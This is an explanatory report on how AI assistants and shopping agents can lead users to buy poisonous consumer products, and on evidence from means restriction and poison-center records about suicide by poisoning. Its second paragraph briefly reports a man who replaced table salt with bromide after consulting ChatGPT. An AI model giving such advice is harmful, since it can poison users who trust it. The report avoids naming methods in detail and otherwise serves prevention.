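# AI assistants and online access to hazardous substances

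## How an assistant's answer can lead to a purchase

People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude many of the questions they used to take to a search engine, a shop clerk or a pharmacist. Some of the answers name substances that can poison, often everyday goods such as cleaning products, pesticides, over-the-counter medicines or food additives. A "purchasable hazard" is any substance that can cause serious poisoning and that an ordinary consumer can buy. Buying one online takes minutes, and some assistants can find the seller or place the order.

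A person who is thinking of suicide may learn of a substance from an assistant's answer, or obtain it sooner because of the answer. A person with no wish to come to harm may also buy something dangerous on an assistant's suggestion, as happened to a man who replaced his table salt with bromide after consulting ChatGPT. Little research covers the whole path from an answer to a poisoning, so judgments about how assistants should behave rely on related evidence: national restrictions on dangerous products, poison-center records, a court ruling on an online retailer's duties, sales laws, and tests of the assistants themselves.

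Anyone in the US or Canada who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour, and the online directory Find A Helpline lists services in other countries. Anyone in the US who suspects a poisoning can reach a poison center day or night at 1-800-222-1222.

One food preservative recurs in the American suicide cases and is at issue in the lawsuit *Scott v. Amazon* and in federal legislation, the Youth Poisoning Protection Act. This report calls it only "the curing salt", following the World Health Organization's advice to journalists. According to WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023), more than 100 studies have examined the link between media reports and suicide. Reviews of them consistently conclude that reports of a suicide can lead to further suicides, and are more likely to do so when they describe the method in detail. WHO therefore asks reporters to leave out the brand name of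 a drug and how the person obtained it, and to take extra care with unusual methods, which publicity can spread.

That advice is based on studies of news coverage, which reaches a whole audience at once, so it applies to a private conversation with an assistant only by analogy. The analogy is close in that an assistant can supply, on request, the details WHO wants newspapers to leave out, such as what the substance was and where it came from.

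### From a name to a parcel

There are five steps between receiving advice and having the substance at home. The user identifies the substance, chooses a product form, finds a seller, places an order and waits for delivery. The product form strongly affects how dangerous the purchase is, because the same substance may be sold diluted or concentrated, in small or large packs.

A chat-only assistant, which answers from its training and cannot look anything up, can help a person identify a substance and choose its form. For someone who did not know the substance existed, learning the name is the hard part, because they can then type it into a search box. *Means restriction for suicide prevention* (2012), an article in *The Lancet*, treats the spread of information about methods as a possible influence on what people in a crisis choose. The assistant adds much less for someone who already knows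 the name.

Web search lets an assistant read current pages, compare listings and return a link to a seller. It can also make the assistant's advice safer, since the assistant can read a product's safety information or a poison center's page before it recommends anything.

A shopping assistant is an AI system that searches for products, recommends them, links to sellers or completes the purchase. ChatGPT is one when its shopping features are in use, though the way it handles orders was still unsettled in 2026. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a tool, released in March to free and paying users, that takes a budget and preferences and shows matching products side by side with their prices, reviews and features. Merchants supply their catalogs through a shared format, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. OpenAI had found its first attempt at in-chat ordering, Instant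 Checkout, too inflexible, so it let merchants go back to using their own checkouts. According to OpenAI, another feature, shopping research, spends a few minutes preparing a buyer's guide, and the user then clicks through to a retailer.

Ordering returned in November, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment system that lets AI agents (assistants that carry out tasks for a user) pay without seeing the card details. The system was first available to Pro subscribers in the US.

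| Step | Chat-only assistant | Assistant with web search | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a substance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing a product form | Yes, from training | Yes, from current pages | Yes, from current listings |
| Finding a seller | Only from training, unchecked | Yes, with a link | Yes, with a listing or link |
| Placing the order | No | No | Some can, with the user's approval |
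| Delivering the parcel | No | No | No |

Users of ChatGPT Wallet approve a purchase by reviewing the items and the total, picking a card and confirming with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). This protects the cardholder from an agent that buys the wrong thing or spends too much, but it is not a safeguard against poisoning. A person at risk of suicide who wants the product will approve it. A person who does not know that the product is dangerous will also approve it, unless the screen carries a warning. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the process over time. If the review disappears, users would also lose their last chance to see a warning before the purchase.

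So far, agents can complete few purchases from start to finish. Some retailers accept shopping agents, while others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). A block stops the agent, but the customer can still open the site and buy. The earlier steps already happen on a large scale. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, and 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend, according to a National Retail Federation figure cited in NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026). For now, the typical risk is that an assistant leads a buyer to the checkout and the buyer completes the purchase.

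The wait for delivery also matters, because any delay between the idea and getting the substance gives the crisis time to pass or somebody time to step in. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, points out that people can move toward a suicidal crisis and back toward stability, sometimes within a single conversation. An assistant cannot speed up delivery, but it can shorten the time before the order is placed.

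### Three people with the same question

Suppose three people use the same words to ask an assistant where to buy a concentrated form of a household chemical. One has an ordinary use for it, such as a cleaning job or a hobby. Another has read that it is a good substitute for something milder and does not know that it is poisonous. The third is thinking of suicide and does not say so.

For a person with an ordinary use, the best answer names a suitable product and a seller and explains how to store and handle the product. Refusing this person is over-refusal, which means declining a request whose answer would have been harmless or protective. Each such refusal does little harm, but the harm adds up across many customers.

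The uninformed buyer benefits more than any other user from a frank, specific explanation of why the product is dangerous for the use they have in mind and what would work instead. If the assistant links to a seller without that warning, someone could be poisoned. If it refuses without explaining why, the buyer keeps the mistaken belief and may look elsewhere.

When a user is at risk of suicide, an assistant should withhold the product, its form and the seller, and focus on helping the person. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, clinicians draw up a written safety plan with the patient that covers warning signs, ways of coping, people to turn to, emergency contacts and steps to make the means of suicide harder to reach. They add that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan, and that an assistant that ends the conversation after showing a crisis number may not be giving adequate support.

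The three good answers conflict over the warning. A plain statement that a product is highly poisonous may keep an uninformed buyer from using it, but it may also tell a person at risk what they wanted to know. Careful wording reduces this conflict but does not remove it. For example, the assistant can say "do not swallow this, and use that instead" without describing amounts or effects.

An assistant that could tell the three apart would avoid most of the difficulty, but the signs are weak. Some people say outright that they intend to die, while others only hint that they feel like a burden or cut off from everyone. Past behaviour is the strongest predictor of suicide, but Saltz and Leibowicz note that most AI systems have no access to that history and no safe way to ask for it. Even trained clinicians predict suicide poorly. The primer quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide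 prevention center, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

When few users are at risk, even a detector that catches most of them can flag mostly people who are not. Suppose 10,000 people ask about a product, ten of them are at risk, and a detector catches 90% of those at risk while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It would flag nine of the ten people at risk and about 500 others, so fewer than one in fifty flagged users would be at risk. Whether such a detector is worth having depends on what the assistant does after a flag. Five hundred false alarms are tolerable if it asks a kind question, or holds back a link while it asks, but not if it locks the account or calls the police.

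### Means restriction and two kinds of filter

Public health has long used means restriction to protect people at risk of suicide who cannot be identified in advance. Means restriction makes a method of suicide harder to obtain or less dangerous, either for everyone or for a person at risk. Laws or changes to the physical environment can restrict means for everyone, such as limits on medicine sales and structural changes to bridges (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025, *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*). For one person, means restriction is the step in a safety plan that puts the means out of reach.

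*Means restriction for suicide prevention* concludes that many people blocked from one method of self-harm do not substitute another, and that those who do tend to turn to less lethal methods. Similarly, *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, found no sign that national restrictions on poisons pushed people toward other equally lethal methods. These findings count against the objection that a determined person will find another way.

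People can also get around a restriction through displacement. In suicide research, including the work of Steeg and colleagues, this usually means moving to another site, such as a second bridge when the first has a barrier. Online, it means that a buyer or questioner who is blocked in one place goes to another seller or source of information. Displacement is the more serious worry for an assistant, because a national ban removes a product from every shop at once, whereas one company's refusal does not affect rival assistants, search engines or retailers. The good results of national bans therefore do not show that a single chatbot's refusals would work as well, though the delay a refusal causes may still have some value.

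A company can use two kinds of filter to limit access to hazardous substances through an assistant. A product-specific filter responds to the product, its concentration or its pack size, regardless of who is asking, while a person-based filter responds to signs that the user is at risk, even if the product is not a restricted one. Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm, which shows a banner with crisis resources in Claude, is an example of the person-based kind that Saltz and Leibowicz list.

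A person-based filter does not inconvenience customers with an ordinary use, but it misses the person at risk who discloses nothing. It also misses the uninformed buyer, who is not at risk of suicide and so shows no sign of it. A product-specific filter reaches both without requiring a guess about anyone's state of mind. It inconveniences every ordinary customer, which is acceptable if the list of products is short and a safer form will do the same job, but hard to defend if the list grows to include many common cleaning products. It also misses a person in crisis who asks about a product that nobody thought to list.

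A filter's effect also depends on whether it acts when the assistant names a substance or when it helps sell it. Blocking every mention of a substance would also block warnings about it, while a rule that blocks only the listing, link or order can still let the assistant explain why the product is dangerous.

### What a poison center does

Deciding which products belong on such a list requires evidence about what people are taking. Much of it comes from poison centers, which advise the public and clinicians on poisonings and record the cases reported to them. The US has 55 centers, and the National Poison Data System (NPDS) pools their records. In 2024 the centers handled nearly 2.1 million human exposures and about 286,000 calls from people who only wanted information, according to the National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024*.

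An exposure is a reported contact with a substance, and most are mild. In 83% of the 2024 cases, the substance was nontoxic or minimally toxic, or had at most a minor effect. Two thirds of all cases needed no medical treatment beyond on-site observation. Much of a poison center's work is therefore giving worried people specific answers about specific products. An assistant that refused to discuss poisons at all would fail people with the same questions.

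Poison-center records are useful here because they cover both unintentional and intentional harm. Of the 2024 exposures, 77.8% were unintentional and 17.7% intentional. Nearly all exposures in children under six were unintentional, but 60.2% of those among 13-to-19-year-olds were intentional. National Capital Poison Center counts major effects or death in 7.6% of intentional exposures and 0.3% of unintentional ones, so intentional exposures led to about six times as many serious outcomes despite being far fewer. The records also include people who survived, whom death statistics leave out, and they identify the substance, so a product coming into use for self-harm can show up as a rise in cases.

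Poison centers record a case only if somebody contacts them, so a person who dies alone may never be counted. The national summary of these cases sorts them by age, substance, reason and severity, but not by where the person heard of the substance or bought it. A rise in cases can suggest that more people are taking a chemical, but linking that rise to online sellers or to an assistant's answer requires other evidence.

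## What happened when countries restricted gas, pesticides and painkiller packs

Poison-center records can show that people are taking a substance, but national restrictions give better evidence of what happens when it becomes harder to get, because researchers can compare suicides before and after the change. This is called a natural experiment because the researchers don't control who faces the restriction or when. Other things that change in the same years, such as unemployment or medical care, may explain part of the result.

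Assessing each case requires both the change in suicides by the restricted method and the change in all suicides, which also reflects any switching to other methods.

### Domestic gas in Britain

People in Britain once cooked and heated their homes with coal gas, which contained carbon monoxide. From 1958 the gas industry gradually replaced it with gas that contained less carbon monoxide and eventually none. The industry made the change for commercial reasons, not to prevent suicide.

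In *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988), Clarke and Mayhew report that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides rose in most other European countries. By 1975, suicide by domestic gas had almost disappeared.

The review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* reports that gas suicides fell from 10.4 to 1.75 per 100,000 people between 1962–63 and 1970–71, while all suicides fell from 24.15 to 16.15. These rates imply that suicides by other methods rose by 0.65 per 100,000, offsetting less than a tenth of the fall in gas suicides. Another study in the review found a much larger rise in suicides by other methods, of 28%.

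The timing suggests that the change in the gas supply caused the fall in suicides. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides declined in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content fell, and concluded that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced the change. The economy is an even less likely explanation, since unemployment rose between 1962 and 1971 while suicides fell. *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, by Kreitman and Platt, found that suicides by methods other than gas were strongly correlated with unemployment between 1955 and 1980 (+0.88). Some of the rise in other methods may therefore have come from a worsening economy rather than from people who could no longer use gas.

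Still, the gas change does not explain the whole decline. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, broke the figures down by age and sex. Among women and younger men, a rise in drug overdoses partly offset the fall in gas deaths, which suggests that some people switched methods. Among older men, overdoses rose only slightly and suicides by every other method also fell, so something besides the gas change was probably reducing suicide in that group.

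In other countries that changed their gas, total suicides fell less or even rose. In Scotland gas suicides fell by 95% between 1962 and 1975, but all suicides fell by only 10%, because increases in other methods offset about three quarters of the drop. In the Netherlands gas suicides almost vanished, but the total rose by 31%. Totals also rose in West Germany, Belgium, Japan and Australia. Clark and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, argued that suicide was already becoming more common in Scotland and the Netherlands, which hid the benefit of the new gas, but they could not rule out that people had switched methods instead.

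The rise of gas as a common method supports their reading. *Suicide epidemics*, a study of newly emerging methods, reports that between 1919 and 1935 the rate of gas suicide among men in England and Wales rose by 7.4 per 100,000, while the rate for all other methods fell by only 0.9. This suggests that few of the men who died by gas would otherwise have died by another method, so many would plausibly have lived if the gas had been harmless.

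### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, about 47 per 100,000. Pesticides, which many small farmers kept at home, accounted for roughly 80% of the deaths. The government had begun banning the most toxic products in the 1980s, and by 2005 the national rate had fallen to 24 per 100,000.

It is hard to say how much of that fall the early bans caused, because hospitals were improving their treatment of poisoning in the same period. *Prospective policy analysis*, a study of how Sri Lanka made its policy on self-poisoning, describes a national prevention strategy from 1998 that also covered public education, survival after poisoning and legal barriers to helping people at risk.

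Sri Lanka allows a better test with a later round of bans, which phased out three pesticides between 2008 and 2011 that had caused many of the remaining deaths. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) used police records to compare the years after the bans with the trend from 2001 to 2010. Between 2011 and 2015 the pesticide suicide rate halved, from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, and the overall suicide rate fell by 21%, from 18.3 to 14.3.

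Suicides by other methods barely rose over those four years, from 9.9 to 10.1 per 100,000. But they had been declining before the bans, so the increase looks much larger when measured against the earlier trend. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than the trend predicted, and there were more suicides by other methods, 394 according to the article's table of results and 645 according to its text. The separate estimate for all suicides was 495 fewer deaths (95% confidence interval 191 to 828). Substitution may therefore have offset a large part of the benefit, but the total still fell.

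Knipe and colleagues considered several other explanations. Farmers used less pesticide after 2010, but use recovered somewhat in 2013 while the suicides kept falling. Unemployment was declining and health care may have been improving, but both changes were too gradual to explain the sharp drop. Hospital records are also evidence that the bans worked. According to *Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka*, admissions for pesticide poisoning fell considerably between 2004 and 2019, and deaths from other kinds of poisoning did not rise to replace those from pesticides.

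### A herbicide in South Korea

South Korean government plans in 1999 and 2005 aimed to reduce self-poisoning with a widely used herbicide while leaving it on the market, but deaths remained high. The government cancelled the herbicide's registration in November 2011 and banned its sale at the end of October 2012.

In *Impact of paraquat regulation on suicide in South Korea* (2016), Cha, Chang and colleagues report that pesticide suicides fell from 5.26 to 2.67 per 100,000 between 2011 and 2013. The 2013 rate was 37% below the previous trend, or about 847 fewer deaths that year. The overall suicide rate fell by 13%, from 34.9 to 30.26 per 100,000, and crop yields did not decline.

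However, the drop in pesticide suicides accounted for only 56% of the fall in all suicides, so something else was also reducing suicide in South Korea. The share was 91% in rural areas but 28% in the largest cities, where few people had easy access to the herbicide. Manufacturers had also withdrawn eight insecticides in 2011, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of restricting the herbicide, though deaths fell the most in the category that included it.

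Myung, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Paraquat Prohibition and Change in the Suicide Rate and Methods*, looked for abrupt changes in monthly suicide figures, adjusting for season, the economy, weather and celebrity suicides. They found a 10% drop in all suicides in March 2012, four months after the government cancelled paraquat's registration. They also concluded that some people had switched to other poisons. The rise in other poisonings offset more than half of the decline in the category that includes paraquat. But they dated that rise to April 2011, seven months before the restriction began, so the restriction could hardly have caused it. They acknowledged that recovery from the 2008 financial crisis might explain part of the overall decline in suicides.

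Longer follow-up strengthens the finding on pesticide suicides and weakens the one on all suicides. *Longer term impact of pesticide bans on suicide in South Korea* estimates that the bans averted 8,353 pesticide suicides between 2012 and 2019, and reports no shift to other poisons. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality*, followed deaths until the end of 2023. Pesticide suicides averaged 244 a month before the ban and 81 after it. The monthly average for all suicides was almost unchanged, at 1,120 before and 1,121 after.

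Those averages don't show that South Korea's suicide rate climbed steeply between 2005 and 2011, or that all suicides declined after the ban in the model used by Kim and colleagues. Nobody knows how many people would have died without the ban, and a simple before-and-after comparison overstates its effect because pesticide suicides were already falling before 2011, as the farming population shrank. Allowing for that earlier decline, Kim and colleagues estimate that the ban averted 10,846 pesticide suicides. Their 95% interval runs from −567 to 29,715, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one almost three times as large as the estimate.

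The total did not fall, mainly because suicides by gas poisoning rose from about 35 a month to about 160. Kim and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people were substituting gas for pesticide. First, the increase in gas suicides began in August 2008, more than three years before the ban. Second, 55% of those who died by pesticide were 65 or older, compared with 7% of those who died by gas. It seems more likely that a new method was spreading among younger people while an old one declined among older people.

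### Paracetamol packs in the UK

In September 1998 the UK limited how much of the painkiller paracetamol (called acetaminophen or Tylenol in the US) shops and pharmacies could sell in one pack. The law put similar limits on aspirin to discourage people from switching to it. This was much weaker than a ban, since people could still buy the drug, go to another shop or use what they already had at home.

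Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, describe a study that found little evidence that the law limiting pack sizes reduced paracetamol deaths in England and Wales, even though deaths fell from an average of 212 a year in the six years before the law to 154 a year in the six years after it. The study, *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, compared this decline with trends in other fatal poisonings. If deaths from drugs without new limits were falling at a similar pace, the limits may have contributed little to the decline.

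Later data were more favorable. Paracetamol suicides in England and Wales fell from 149 in 1997 to 69 in 2009, according to the review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*. Those counts give a fall of 54%, although the review states 43%. Suicides of all kinds fell by 3%, from 4,830 to 4,682. The drop of 80 paracetamol suicides a year is too small to stand out in a total of that size.

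*Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol*, a comparison of the UK and Ireland, notes that studies of Scotland did not find this benefit and that some commentators dispute it even for England and Wales. Scottish hospitals still admit about 5,800 people a year for paracetamol poisoning, according to *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*. In Ireland, which set smaller packs in 2001, calls to the national poison center suggested that people took smaller overdoses in the first two years. Australia introduced its own limits in February 2025, too recently for a full evaluation, according to *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*.

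### How far a restriction can move the total

Restricting a method can reduce a country's total suicides more when that method accounts for a large share of them. The last column of this table shows how much total suicides would have fallen if only deaths by the restricted method had changed.

| Restriction and years compared | Method's share of all suicides at the start | Fall in suicides by the method | Fall in all suicides | Fall expected from the method alone |
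|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic gas, England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 43% | 83% | 33% | 36% |
| Pesticides, Sri Lanka, 2011 to 2015 | 46% | 50% | 21% | 23% |
| Herbicide, South Korea, 2011 to 2013 | 15% | 49% | 13% | 7% |
| Paracetamol packs, England and Wales, 1997 to 2009 | 3% | 54% | 3% | 2% |

In England and Wales after the gas change, and in Sri Lanka, the total fell slightly less than the drop in deaths from the restricted method would predict, which is consistent with modest substitution. In South Korea, and in England and Wales after the pack limits, it fell by more, so other causes must have contributed. The paracetamol row is most relevant to products sold online, which usually account for a small share of suicides. Restricting such a product could be fully effective without visibly changing the national total. An evaluation would therefore have to measure deaths and poisonings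 from the product itself and check separately for a rise in those from likely substitutes.

Pooled results have the same pattern. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, drawing on a review of 62 studies from 26 countries, reports that after a poison was restricted, suicides by that poison fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000. Total suicides fell by a median of only 0.09 per 100,000, and in a quarter of cases they rose by 1.65 or more. These are raw changes, sometimes over decades, so they include the effects of other events as well as the restriction. They are a reason not to promise a large fall in total suicides, but they do not show that restrictions fail.

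The strongest evidence is for pesticide bans. The latest overview, which Steeg and colleagues published in December 2025, covers 20 systematic reviews with 179 separate studies. In the better studies published since 2017, bans reduced pesticide suicides by 28% to 61% and total suicides by 7% to 45%. An earlier umbrella review, *National or population level interventions addressing the social determinants of mental health*, reports smaller falls of 24% to 40% for pesticide suicides and 8% to 24% for total suicides. There is less evidence that bans reduce total suicides in rich countries. *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* found five studies from these countries. All five showed a fall in pesticide suicides, but only the one from Taiwan showed a fall in total suicides, of 7%. The South Korean studies did not report total suicides.

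Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality. The standard was strict, since two serious lapses were enough for that rating. Most often, these were failing to register a plan in advance and failing to list the excluded studies. Some of the reviews were published before the main register existed. A more serious problem, which better reviewing could not fix, is that almost all the underlying studies are observational.

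Weaker restrictions have worked less well. Steeg and colleagues found that bans worked better than licensing, and that pack limits for paracetamol reduced hospital admissions more consistently than deaths. *Paraquat at 63*, a review of the herbicide's regulation, describes countries that first asked for signatures or prescriptions and later banned the product because deaths had not fallen. However, Cha and colleagues note that Taiwan's early bans had no clear benefit because they left out the pesticides that caused most of the deaths.

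### Why a restriction can save lives

Many suicidal crises are short. Myung and colleagues cite a Sri Lankan study in which about half the patients had taken poison less than 30 minutes after deciding to harm themselves, and 85% had chosen the poison because it was available. *Characteristics of non-fatal self-poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Rajapakse, Griffiths and Christensen, 2013) reviewed 23 studies and found that the most common trigger was a conflict with another person. Someone who has nothing dangerous within reach during such a crisis may never make an attempt.

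People who still attempt suicide may survive, because the substitute method is often less lethal. Rajapakse and colleagues describe this pattern in Sri Lanka, where the suicide rate halved after 1995 but non-fatal self-poisoning stayed common. In South Korea, the proportion of pesticide poisonings that were fatal fell after 2011, according to Cha and colleagues.

A short formula combines the two mechanisms:

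deaths averted = N × b × (f1 − s × f2)

N is the number of attempts people would have made by the restricted method, and b is the share of those attempts that the restriction blocks. An attempt by this method is fatal with probability f1. Of the people blocked, a share s switch to a substitute, which is fatal with probability f2.

These figures are invented and describe no real method: N = 100, b = 0.6, f1 = 0.4, s = 0.5 and f2 = 0.1. The restriction blocks 60 attempts, of which 24 would have been fatal. Half of those 60 people switch to another method, and three of the 30 who switch die. The restriction therefore averts 24 − 3 = 21 deaths.

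Even if everyone switches (s = 1), the restriction averts 18 deaths because the substitute is less lethal. It fails to save lives only if s × f2 is at least as large as f1, which requires a substitute at least as lethal as the original. If nine in ten people switched to a substitute with a fatality of 0.5, three more people would die than without the restriction.

The formula covers only one round of attempts. People who survive may try again, and how often they do varies widely. In the Sri Lankan part of a WHO trial, 4% of patients who received usual care made another attempt within 18 months. In a recent English sample of people who had overdosed on paracetamol, 84% had harmed themselves before. If a tenth of the 21 people saved in the example later died by suicide, the number saved would fall to about 19.

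The formula also has only two outcomes for an attempt, blocked or unchanged. Under a pack limit, the person often still takes an overdose, but a smaller and less dangerous one. Adding N × (1 − b) × (f1 − f1′) would include this benefit, where f1′ is the lower fatality rate of the attempts that go ahead. The formula omits injuries among survivors and the burden on people who wanted the product for an ordinary purpose.

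For a single AI assistant, b is the most uncertain number, because it is lower when people turn to another seller or source of information. If an assistant's refusal stopped only 5% of attempts instead of 60%, the 21 deaths averted in the example would fall to fewer than two.

### Buyers who plan ahead

The argument from short crises applies better to people who use something already in the house than to people who go out to buy a substance for the purpose. The English sample with so many repeat patients allows a comparison of the two groups. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* (Brand, Bale and colleagues, 2024) covers 127 consecutive patients who came to a large general hospital over eight months in 2022. Clinicians asked where the tablets had come from and scored most patients on the Beck Suicide Intent Scale, on which a higher score suggests a stronger wish to die.

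Of the patients, 77% had taken paracetamol that was already at home, 17% had bought it for the overdose, and 6% had used tablets from both sources. The buyers had an average intent score of 11.2, compared with 6.8 for those who used what was at home, and the buyers took larger overdoses. Patients who had bought at least some of the tablets needed the antidote more often.

The comparison is based on few patients, since only 22 had bought all their tablets and 19 of them had an intent score. Most of the 127 patients were young and female. The study left out anyone who died before reaching the hospital or never went. Brand and colleagues note that households may have stocked up during the pandemic, which would raise the share of tablets found at home. In an earlier study at the same hospital, which included only larger overdoses, the share was 53%.

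A sales limit would therefore have directly affected fewer than a quarter of these patients, but they were the ones at greater risk. It could help the rest only indirectly, by reducing the amount kept at home. Brand and colleagues recommend smaller packs. They also advise households to keep less paracetamol and store it securely, especially if a family member has a history of self-harm. An assistant could pass on the storage advice to anyone who asks about keeping medicines at home.

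Someone who orders a hazardous product online is probably more like the buyers than the other patients, because ordering takes planning and the parcel takes time to arrive. None of the four national cases tested this situation directly, and the delay could arguably make restriction either more or less useful.

On one view, the wait for delivery already prevents many of the deaths that a restriction would otherwise prevent. People in a brief crisis may change their minds before the parcel comes, and those who still want to use it are more determined and have had days to find an alternative. In the formula, s is therefore higher, and f2 may be too. If s = 0.9 and f2 = 0.3, with the other figures unchanged, the restriction averts about eight deaths instead of 21.

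But planning may also make an attempt with the blocked method more lethal than an impulsive one, which raises f1. With f1 = 0.6, s = 0.8 and f2 = 0.3, the restriction prevents about 22 deaths, slightly more than in the original example. Restriction can therefore still save lives when intent is stronger, depending on how much more lethal the blocked product is than whatever the person would use next.

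Restricting online orders can also protect people whose suicidal intent passes before delivery. A person may place an order during a crisis and feel better two days later, but the parcel still arrives. The substance is then already in the house when the next crisis comes. An assistant that declines to help with the order could therefore prevent an impulsive attempt weeks later.

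## What poison-center records show about chemicals bought online

None of the four national restrictions involved a product that people mainly order online, but the curing salt is closer to being one. Most households have no reason to keep it, so a person who takes it probably had to obtain it first, and several online retailers in the US have sold it to the public. Its use in suicide is recent enough that researchers can follow it from the earliest reported cases.

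### The curing salt in the national database

When someone contacts a US poison center about an exposure, a specialist records the patient's age and sex, the substance, the reason, the treatment and the outcome in coded fields, and anything else in a free-text field. Researchers can count the coded fields nationwide through the National Poison Data System (NPDS), but to check them against the full case notes, they have to ask each center for its records.

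A 2021 review of poison-center records from 2009 to 2019 shows how much the case notes can change the count. The researchers started with 390 exposures in a broad category that covers the curing salt and related compounds. Removing accidents, adverse reactions and recreational misuse left 42 cases. The researchers requested notes on all 42 and received 35, of which only 20 involved the curing salt. They excluded three of those, including an accident and a call about an exposure that might not have happened, which left 17. All 17 were from 2018 and 2019, and the number roughly tripled between those years.

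Another review from 2021 covered July 2015 to June 2020 and used only the coded fields. It found 47 exposures to the curing salt alone that were coded as suspected suicide, and kept the 44 with a recorded outcome. There were none in the first two years, and the number rose from 2017 onward.

The 2009–2019 review found 17 cases, while the five-year review searched the same database over overlapping years and found 44. The team that read the notes attributed the gap to coding errors, which probably explain part of it. But the five-year review searched for the curing salt itself, which should have excluded many of the wrong products, and it included the first half of 2020, when cases were rising. The 2009–2019 review may also have missed some real cases, because seven sets of notes never arrived. Its count of 17 is best read as a minimum, and the count of 44 as including some mistakes.

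Mudan and Lebin (2025), who had also worked on the 2009–2019 review, continued the series in the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. They found 172 single-substance exposures in the broad category between 2020 and 2023. Both reviewed the coded records and kept the 106 cases that they agreed involved the curing salt and had an intentional or unknown reason. This time they did not request the notes, so they could exclude a case coded as a different product but could not detect a wrong code. The count is also too low because they left out anyone who had taken a second substance.

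The cases peaked at 39 in 2022 and fell to 29 in 2023, which leaves 38 for 2020 and 2021 together. These numbers are too small to credit the fall to the retailers that had stopped selling the product by then, or to the first state sales laws. If the cases occurred independently, chance would often produce a difference of ten between two years like these. Mudan and Lebin write that fatal exposures continue to increase, but their graph shows both cases and deaths falling in 2023.

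Poison-center records also call for caution because reporting is voluntary. A hospital can treat a poisoned patient without calling a poison center, and how often hospitals call varies by area. Doctors have less reason to call for advice once they know how to treat an unfamiliar poisoning, so calls could fall while the number of poisonings holds steady. Calls can also rise without an increase in poisonings if publicity about a chemical prompts doctors to recognize and report cases they would once have missed.

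### How many deaths the centers miss

Death records show much higher numbers. Khan, Barber and Azrael (*Suicide and Life-Threatening Behavior*, 2024) used the National Violent Death Reporting System, which collects medical examiners' and police reports from participating states. They found 260 suicides involving the curing salt or a close chemical relative between 2018 and 2020, in 37 states and one territory. About 179 of these deaths (69%) occurred in 2020. Poison centers nationwide recorded 38 cases in 2020 and 2021 combined, including people who survived. Even allowing for the cases that Mudan and Lebin left out, the centers clearly learned of only a small share of cases.

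Khan and colleagues also read the investigators' reports, which describe a planned method spreading among young people. These were typically students with known depression, and some had learned about the method in online forums. They resemble the English patients who had bought paracetamol for an overdose.

A count by researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, covers more years and every state. Mack, Kaczkowski and colleagues (2024), in the *Journal of Safety Research*, counted at least 768 suicides between 2018 and July 2023 under a death-certificate code that includes the curing salt. The code also covers other substances, so some of the 768 people took something else. The count may also miss some deaths, because a certificate that describes a poisoning only in general terms may be given a different code. The 768 deaths were about 0.3%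 of the 268,972 suicides in the same period, so the effect of a restriction would be too small to see in the national total.

The most direct test of poison-center records comes from New York. Bloom, Sharpe and colleagues (2024), in *JAMA Network Open*, searched the medical examiners' files for New York City and for Onondaga County, which includes Syracuse, and then looked for the same people in the records of the state's two poison centers. The medical examiners had attributed 36 suicides to the curing salt, 34 of them with laboratory evidence. None occurred from 2000 to 2018, and the number rose every year from 2019 to 2022. The poison centers had recorded seven intentional cases for the same places and years.

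Only one of the 36 people who died appeared in a poison center's records as a case involving the curing salt. Most never reached a hospital, so no doctor had reason to call a center. Of the five who were taken to a hospital, one was reported correctly and another was recorded as an overdose of a different drug. Bloom and colleagues found no report for the other three.

Poison centers also miss most deaths from other poisons. Bloom and colleagues cite an earlier study of New York City in which 2.4% of all poisoning deaths identified by medical examiners appeared in the poison center's database, compared with one in 36, or 2.8%, in their own study. Multiplying the national poison-center figures by 36 would still be a mistake, because New York's medical examiners prefer a laboratory test before they name this cause of death, and many others have no such standard. The share of deaths reported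 to poison centers may also vary by place.

| Source | What it counts | Place and period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of 2009–2019 | Intentional cases, checked against notes | US poison centers, 2009–2019 | 17 |
| Five-year review | Cases coded as suspected suicide, one substance only | US poison centers, July 2015–June 2020 | 44 |
| Mudan and Lebin | Cases coded as intentional or unknown, one substance only | US poison centers, 2020–2023 | 106 |
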